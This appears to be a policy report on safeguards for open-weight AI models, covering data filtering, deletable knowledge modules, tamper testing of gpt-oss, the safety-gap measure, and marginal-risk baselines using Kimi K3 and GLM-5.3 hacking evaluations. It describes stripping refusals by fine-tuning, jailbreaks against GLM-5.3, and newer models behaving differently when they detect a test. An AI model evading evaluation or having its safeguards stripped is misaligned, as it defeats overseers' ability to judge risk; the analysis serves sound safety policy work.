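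Developers of open-weight biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open have left viral data out of training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues tested this approach on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins and help researchers predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting other proteins. But retraining on the removed sequences, which came from a public database, restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

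The cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models tested, which had 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that rate held, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost around $8,000. That is a long extrapolation, and a language model might behave differently.

An attacker must have the right text to get around filtering, whether by fine-tuning the model or by supplying it with documents. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed knowledge is hard to find, scattered or difficult to recognise, and worst when it is free to download.

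### Why hacking is harder to filter

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a limited set of documents, such as the properties of a particular pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering has worked for biology but not for toxic language, which takes no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues say very narrow scientific topics also seem hard to remove, perhaps because a model can infer them from related fields.

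Hacking depends less on a separate body of facts. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, predict what it will do and notice where the programmer went wrong. It needs the same skills to fix the flaw, and most of them to write software. Filtering out only attack manuals would leave these skills in place, while a filter strict enough to remove them would ruin the model for programming, one of the main reasons people use such models.

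Hacking is also easier for a model to practise than laboratory biology. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. A computer can check whether the text is right, so the model can learn by trial and error without an expert writing out the answers. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure for a pathogen that easily. The shortage of training data that might slow an attacker in biology is therefore much less of a problem in cybersecurity.

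No published test seems to show that filtering training data keeps a capable model from learning to hack. Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive from defensive skills as an open question.

### Removable modules

Filtering misses some hazardous documents, and it leaves the developer with no version of the model that has the hazardous knowledge for vaccine researchers or other trusted users. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on methods that let a model learn hazardous material but confine that knowledge to weights the developer can delete.

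Shilov and colleagues, whose project came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reserved a small part of each layer of a model for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those weights, which the team set to zero after training. Restoring the biology knowledge then took 92 million tokens of further training, as many as for a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

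Surprisingly, the method also catches some material that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also changes mainly those weights. In a test with English and Spanish stories, researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

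Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a module of extra weights for each topic. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Virology text always trained the virology module, but it trained the shared weights only about half the time. Deleting a module removed its topic about as well as filtering, and one training run replaced five. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM removed the topics more thoroughly than filtering. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted the removed topics as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

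GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the tampering test used only about half a million tokens per topic, roughly 600 times fewer than in Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could carry out a dangerous task. The cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, so the test shows that deleting that module removed knowledge of the literature, but not whether it removed the ability to hack.

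Anthropic describes the results in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* as preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Roland and colleagues did not know whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that it did in a related design, which uses a model made up of many specialised parts called experts. Hazardous knowledge stayed in the designated experts during that training, and the developer can remove them before release.

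Before releasing the weights, the developer has to delete the module, because anyone who downloads a switched-off module can switch it back on. The developer may also keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users, and a thief could steal that copy, whereas filtering doesn't create one. Neither approach stops a model from using dangerous information in documents it is given, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge.

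### How much credit each claim has earned

The ratings below are judgements from this evidence. They apply to models whose weights are public.

| Claim | Credit |
|---|---|
| "The model has unlearned hazardous biology" | Little against anyone who can fine-tune |
| "We filtered the training data", without figures | None until tests show that the knowledge is missing |
| Thorough filtering of a broad field of biology, with tampering tests | Substantial against users who can't fine-tune and don't have the right documents; moderate against skilled people without good data; little against a well-funded expert group |
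| Removal of viral data from a protein model | Little, if the sequences are public |
| Filtering of hacking skills | Almost none so far |
| Deletion of a hazardous module before release | Similar to filtering in small tests; unproven in leading models |

The third row is the strongest claim that evidence supports for any built-in safeguard so far, and that evidence comes mostly from models far weaker than the ones now raising concern. To justify the same claim about a leading model, a developer would have to test that model with access to documents and search tools. For cybersecurity, policymakers should assume that a released model has whatever hacking skill its general programming ability allows.

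## Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Developers usually test a model with its refusals in place, but someone who wants to do harm with published weights will use the most dangerous version they can make or find. So there is a strong argument for judging a release by its worst-case capability, which is the most harmful ability that a capable adversary could draw out of the weights.

### The argument and its weak points

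Adversaries can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't respond once the weights are public. Assessments should therefore consider the model an adversary could make. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adopts this standard. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and published it in November 2026, three months after announcing GLM-5.3.

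There is strong evidence that adversaries can remove a model's refusals, but weaker evidence that they can teach it knowledge it never learned. The evidence is also weaker for the largest models, which take expensive hardware and scarce skills to run and retrain, though one skilled team can publish its result for everybody else. These exceptions don't defeat the case for worst-case testing, because the test takes account of them. If filtering has left a gap in the model's knowledge that is hard to fill, the testers will struggle to fill it too, and the model's low score will reflect a safeguard that lasts.

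The developer mostly can't respond, but other people can. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Under the framework, the acceptable level of capability therefore depends on how much harm a society can absorb. A risk estimate has to cover society's defences and the number of people who would misuse the model, as well as worst-case capability.

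Tests of the published version help policymakers judge the risk from ordinary users, but they can't support a claim about the risk from a determined group.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful uses before release. In that study, Wallace and colleagues acted as an adversary with machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed this adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch.

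OpenAI researchers worked on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on the tasks it attempts. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, it refused almost none of them, and its general ability did not fall. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

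One biology test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the published model would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

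Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the danger level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
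|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

Tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, were less favourable to OpenAI's case than the company's own. Matching o3 is also not very reassuring, because o3 was itself close to the High threshold and beat the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, according to METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

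Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so an adversary with much less money could probably have achieved a good part of it.

Fine-tuning for hacking achieved little. The original model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After fine-tuning, the model's score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The model often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

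These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and developers work hard to fix them for commercial reasons, so a reassuring result on a hacking test can quickly go out of date. Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability only a year after the gpt-oss release.

### The outside review and the release

METR reviewed the methods before the release, within narrow limits. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

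The review improved the test. METR asked for further checks on the protocol questions, and OpenAI corrected a version that had overstated the models' performance. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight.

METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and counts five as implemented. The sixth was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it set them.

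OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might add a small amount. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

The decision looks reasonable on the published scores. But readers outside the company can't check the most important step, which was concluding from those scores that the model was below High.

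### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much a test with safeguards in place can understate the danger. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. To measure dangerous ability directly, they would have needed realistic questions about weapons with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. They used a substitute:

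E = a × c

Here *E* is the estimated dangerous ability, *a* is the model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the accuracy, so the safety gap is roughly *a* times the rise in *c*.

The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. One of their methods for removing safeguards was to fine-tune each model on 51 harmful examples. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After the safeguards were removed, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

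If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every model size, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest Llama model and 0.77 for the largest. The measured gap also grew with size in both families. With safeguards in place, E stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, large or small, so a developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would have seen almost no increase in danger as the models grew.

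The figures are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one model is. A model that complied with every request and guessed every answer would score 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate its ability. The study covered only two families of models, with ordinary refusal training.

Stripping a model's safeguards can also damage it. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in larger models. Another method, which edits the weights without further training, barely reduced quality. Testers who try only one method may therefore underestimate how useful a stripped model can be.

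A small gap between a model's scores before and after stripping doesn't show that the model is safe. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss didn't refuse, so its gap would have been close to zero however well it could hack. A model with thoroughly filtered training data may also have a small gap, but because it lacks dangerous knowledge. For a release decision, the score after stripping matters more than the gap, which mainly shows how far the ordinary test understates the danger.

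### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Let T be the most dangerous result that the testers achieved and W the model's worst-case capability. If the test measures ability accurately, then

T ≤ W

because an adversary with the same resources could do what the testers did, and might do better. A T above the danger level therefore shows that the model is dangerous, but a T below it leaves open whether W is above it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making this point to Canada's House of Commons. Krueger said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

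Concordia AI and Z.ai instead say in their framework that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract from the weights. This holds only for adversaries no better equipped than the testers. OpenAI's result may well be an upper limit on what a hobbyist could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, but it isn't one for a group with better data or a hobbyist using better methods a few years later.

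Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the model's limit. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several AI agents divide up the work. They also did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some newer models pose a further problem because they can distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested.

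The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow while the model works on a task. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute that found models completed more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, and that earlier tests had set the limit too low. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk being discovered.

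A lower bound can still be informative. In one of the biology tests, having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its score. In hacking, none of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. When several different methods all stall at about the same level, one more method of the same kind is less likely to produce a large jump. These results are weak evidence about methods nobody has invented yet.

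Policymakers should therefore ask for a test result below the danger level by a stated margin. Nobody has a good way to calculate this margin. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how much hidden ability simple modifications can bring out in open-weight models. For gpt-oss, outsiders can't tell what margin OpenAI had, because the company didn't publish its threshold.

### Which adversary to assume

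Worst-case results and claims of durability mean little unless the developer describes the adversary it assumed. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an adversary and gives two worked examples. The table compares these examples with the adversary in OpenAI's study.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Criminal group | Adversary in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Little beyond consumer apps | Can build tools around a model | Can retrain a model |
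| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Basic | Can collect specialist data |
| Organisation | One person | Five people, informal leadership | Not stated |
| Facilities | Shared university laboratory | Hacking tools and rented infrastructure | Strong training infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Seven figures for computing |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week | Not stated |

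The researcher already knows the biology, so a test should examine whether the model helps a trained person plan and deal with practical obstacles. The criminals know less about their targets, so a test should examine how much the model speeds up their research and fills in what they don't know. A developer who described both as "moderately capable" would not know which test to run.

Many developers are this vague. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. Magic, which develops AI for programming, described its adversary as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere and Nvidia didn't describe any adversary. Zhang's scheme would make such policies easier to compare, but Zhang has not yet tried it in a real evaluation.

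The researcher in Zhang's example doesn't need to be able to retrain a model, because people share modified copies. This also explains an apparent mismatch in OpenAI's study, where the danger level concerns help for novices but the assumed adversary has expert skills and a large budget. A novice could use a model that an expert had retrained.

A worst-case test should therefore specify both the most capable group likely to share a modified copy and the least skilled person who could do serious harm with it. The group sharing it may mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI had excluded that case from the study.

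Policymakers who test for the worst case can reasonably assume an adversary with limited resources. Critics can rightly object that almost no capable model would pass if tested against the strongest possible adversary, since a national weapons laboratory could probably find some harmful use for any good model. But anyone who could train an equally good model from scratch gains little from a release, and Wallace and colleagues excluded such adversaries when testing gpt-oss.

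Even below that limit, a seven-figure budget is unusual for a terrorist plot. Zhang cites an analysis of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent, so a policymaker concerned with mass-casualty attacks has to consider well-funded groups too.

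Policymakers can also make the standard stricter than they intend by counting the risk of tampering twice. Under the framework, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, partly because people can modify it. That makes sense if testers measured the published version. If they first removed its safeguards and retrained it, the measurement already reflects tampering, so lowering the danger level for that reason counts the same risk again.

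OpenAI assumed a well-funded adversary and still released gpt-oss, so the standard doesn't block every model. It will probably block more as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High.

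## Measuring the risk that a release adds

A worst-case test estimates what an adversary could do with a model, but the adversary may already be able to do much of it with other tools. OpenAI relied partly on this point when it compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. If equally good help is already free to download, releasing another source of it may add little risk. The strength of that argument depends mostly on what the developer compares the model with.

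### Marginal, total and residual risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take from an international safety standard. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools:

marginal risk = total risk with the release − total risk without it

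The baseline is the existing tools and models that determine the second term. Residual risk is the risk that remains after subtracting the reduction that safeguards have been shown to provide.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools. A developer then publishes a model whose safeguards stop only some misuse. Criminals use the model in 40 successful attacks a year, 20 of which they would have carried out anyway with older tools. The model's residual risk is 40 attacks, its marginal risk is 20, and the total risk to society is 120. The developer could report 20 attacks and a critic 120, and both could be correct because they are measuring different risks.

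Marginal risk is usually the easiest of the three to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have good data on how likely one is, but testers can still give two models the same task and compare the results. But a difference in test scores is only a rough guide to a difference in harm, and a release that adds very little risk can still add it to a total risk that is already too high.

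### The argument from what is already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate over open weights. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm that counts against a release is the harm it adds, which may be less than all the harm people could do with the model.
2. People can already do some of that harm without the model. It may give out facts about pathogens that are also on Wikipedia.
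3. Some existing defences work just as well against attackers who use AI. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. Defenders can improve their defences, sometimes with the help of the same open models.
5. Where the ability is already available and the defences hold, withholding one more source of it therefore protects little.

The conclusion depends on conditions that Kapoor and colleagues did not find in every case. They judged that open image models added considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models far more easily than Photoshop. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

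"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models added risk, but their gaps are not evidence that the added risk was small.

The second premise goes out of date fastest. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They also based their low rating on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between them. By July 2026, an open-weight model could complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself.

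Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of.

### Three baselines for Kimi K3

That model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in mid-July 2026. Within three days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies host the model.

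The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In one, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. In the other, they attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

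| Baseline | Kimi K3's result | Added hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Completed the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, which no search engine can do | Large |
| Best closed models | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5; gained the most serious kind of control in 0 of 41 browser tasks, against 20 | None |
| Best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 | Reached step 17 on average, against 11; scored 32% on the browser test, against 24% | Moderate |

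A developer could truthfully say that the same model adds a lot of risk, none or something in between, depending on the comparison. For a release decision, the most useful comparison is with GLM-5.2, which was the best hacking model that the public could already download and keep. Web search is a reasonable baseline for harms that depend mainly on information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. But newer models can also act on information, which a search engine can't do.

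The average result understates what Kimi K3 added beyond GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, but anyone can download Kimi K3. An attacker who can easily retry may care more about that one success than about the average of 17 steps. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and tripping an alarm carried no penalty. The two institutes call their results preliminary.

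A model can also add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it has no new abilities. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times. Comparing models' abilities over the same number of attempts does not account for these extra runs.

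### Why a closed model is a poor baseline

A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that someone planning harm can use it, and its provider can block users or withdraw it. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. The average of 28.5 steps may therefore be much higher than a member of the public could reach with those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so there was little difference between its full ability and what a user could get from it.

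Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, assuming that closed models are safe, because people find ways around a provider's safeguards too. If a simple trick reliably defeats the safeguards, the closed model's abilities are available for as long as the trick works. Once the provider discovers the problem, it can end that access for everyone, which nobody can do for published weights.

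The strength of safeguards also varies. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, so independent testers should repeat the comparison. It is still the right kind of comparison, because it measures what an attacker can get from each model with the safeguards running.

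The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases a developer's duties on how the new model compares with the best closed models. Models above that level need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well below it need only lighter measures such as simplified testing and self-governance. Kimi K3's hacking results would probably qualify it for the lighter measures, although it was better at hacking than any model the public could download in June. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, but its scale still gives too much weight to closed models, which attackers may be unable to use freely.

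Policymakers can estimate the risk that a release adds by comparing the new model, with its safeguards removed, to published models with theirs removed and to closed models as the public receives them.

### Ten releases that each add 5%

A baseline of other open-weight models has a different problem, which is that it rises with every release. Suppose a policymaker approves any model that adds no more than 5% to the total risk at the time, and ten developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 5%. The total risk is then

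1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start. Risk has risen by about 63%, yet every release passed the test. If the policymaker had measured each release against the original level, the second would already have failed, because it brought the total to 10.25% above that level. To keep the whole series within 5%, each of the ten releases could add only about 0.49%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

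The calculation illustrates a flaw in the test but doesn't predict how fast risk will grow. Ten models with the same abilities would mostly duplicate each other, so the later ones would add much less than 5%. Defences also improve, and if they reduced the total risk by about 4.8% after each release, it would return to its starting level each time. But a 5% test doesn't check whether either is happening.

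A fixed baseline would stop the drift, but it has other drawbacks. If the baseline were the technology of 2023, even a mediocre new model might fail, although blocking it would protect nobody while better models remain available. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards could also hold back careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep", and does not choose between the two.

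Using both baselines seems better than choosing one. A moving baseline shows what this release would change, and a fixed one shows whether total risk is still tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises setting limits with a margin of safety because estimates of risk are so uncertain. If total risk exceeds the limit but the latest release adds almost nothing, blocking that release won't help much. The government then has to reduce the total another way, such as by paying for better defences.

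### When rivals will publish anyway

Developers can answer the rising-baseline objection by arguing that they cannot prevent what their rivals publish, so holding one company to an old baseline may lose it customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, that a rival's unsafeguarded model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". The framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards in that case, but only if it confirmed the facts, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen companies and other organisations with published frameworks made some allowance for what competitors do.

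The reply is strongest when the rival has already published its weights. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so there is less reason to share Williams and colleagues' doubt that companies can judge competitors' models accurately. The rival's model also stays in the baseline, because nobody can withdraw it.

Even then, a second dangerous model adds no misuse only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three, and doubt all of them:

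- People planning harm know about the first model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The last seems especially doubtful, since one model may be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code.

There is also a moral objection to counting only the risk that a release adds. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk, and that accepting it makes cooperation harder. Williams and colleagues give the legal analogy of a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts hold all five liable, because otherwise they could harm the worker with none of them to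 blame.

A government, unlike a developer, can apply the same rule to every company within its borders. No company can then justify a release by citing similar models from domestic rivals. Companies can still cite models from foreign rivals, an argument known in export control as foreign availability. Both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came from Chinese companies, so an American or European ban on domestic releases would not have kept either off the internet.

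Foreign availability is a good argument for release if a foreign model is already public and tests confirm that it is comparable. A forecast that a comparable model will appear next year supports only the weaker claim that withholding the domestic model would delay access to its capabilities by only a year.

### What a refusal buys

If a comparable model appears after *t* months, withholding the weights prevents at most *t* months of added misuse. It also delays the model's benefits by *t* months, including for defenders who would have used it.

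For Kimi K3, *t* would have been short. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot published the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI's September assessment found it to be the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. If Moonshot alone had withheld its weights, it would have delayed public access to this level of hacking ability by only weeks. Nobody could have been sure of that in July, and Z.ai might have waited longer if Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.

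Developers with the most capable models can gain more time by holding back their weights, because nobody else has anything comparable to publish. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how much time. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

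Two later results are consistent with that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June.

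The risk from open-weight models can grow even if the gap stays the same. If open-weight and closed models improve at the same pace, open-weight models will stay five months behind but become able to do much more damage. The gap gives defenders notice of what will soon be freely available, and its value depends on what they do with the time.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to a selected group of them. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks, followed about four months after the announcement.

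But a published fix can also help attackers until users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model inferred the flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that read the files and stole the saved passwords of someone who had only loaded a web page. Defenders who spend the extra months only on finding flaws may give attackers more fixes to study. They also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it installed.

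AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a gap of four to eight months for general performance, but a similar gap in biology would probably give less protection, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes. A few months might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders. Policymakers who justify a delay as time to prepare should be able to say what they will prepare and show that they can finish in that time.

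### When a safeguard matters even if marginal risk is low

A developer can estimate a low marginal risk for two different reasons. The model may be dangerous, but no more dangerous than others that people can already download, so removing its safeguards adds little risk. Or the model may lack a dangerous ability because the developer filtered its training data, in which case the low estimate depends entirely on the filtering. Policymakers should find out which reason a developer is claiming, because the second needs evidence that the safeguard withstands tampering.

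*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that it had removed hacking data from the model's training set before releasing the weights. AISI then found that the model matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model from five months earlier. The model might have been even better with the missing data, but removing the data did not keep its hacking ability below that of earlier open-weight models, so the removal can't support a claim of low marginal risk.

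Safeguards can also prevent some misuse when an equally dangerous model is already public. Suppose 100 people would misuse a popular new model if it had no safeguards, but only 60 of them know about the older model and have the equipment to run it. The new model's safeguards could still stop some of the other 40, at least until someone shares a copy without them that is just as easy to find and run.

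Accidents differ from misuse because they can harm people who never sought out a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad health advice, or from a model that assists a suicide attempt, is likely to grow with the number of people exposed. A second poorly safeguarded model with a million users of its own adds to that harm even if it is no worse than the first. Most of these users don't want to remove the safeguards, so ordinary refusal training can be useful against accidents.

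The new model will also become part of the baseline for the next one. If its developer leaves out a durable safeguard because a rival did, the next developer can point to two models without it instead of one. This reason for including the safeguard is weaker where capable older models already meet the demand for misuse. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing the image models that are already public, however well protected future ones are, and suggest acting against the distribution of specially tailored models and of the images themselves.

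## Who should have to prove what, and how certainly

The evidence about a release is rarely conclusive. OpenAI never disclosed the danger threshold it used to judge gpt-oss, and nobody knows how much more a better-equipped adversary could have got out of the model. Policymakers still have to allow a release or stop it, so the outcome often depends on who has to prove what.

### Three questions that people run together

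Arguments about the burden of proof usually mix three questions:

1. Who must produce the evidence?
2. Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
3. How certain must the decision-maker be?

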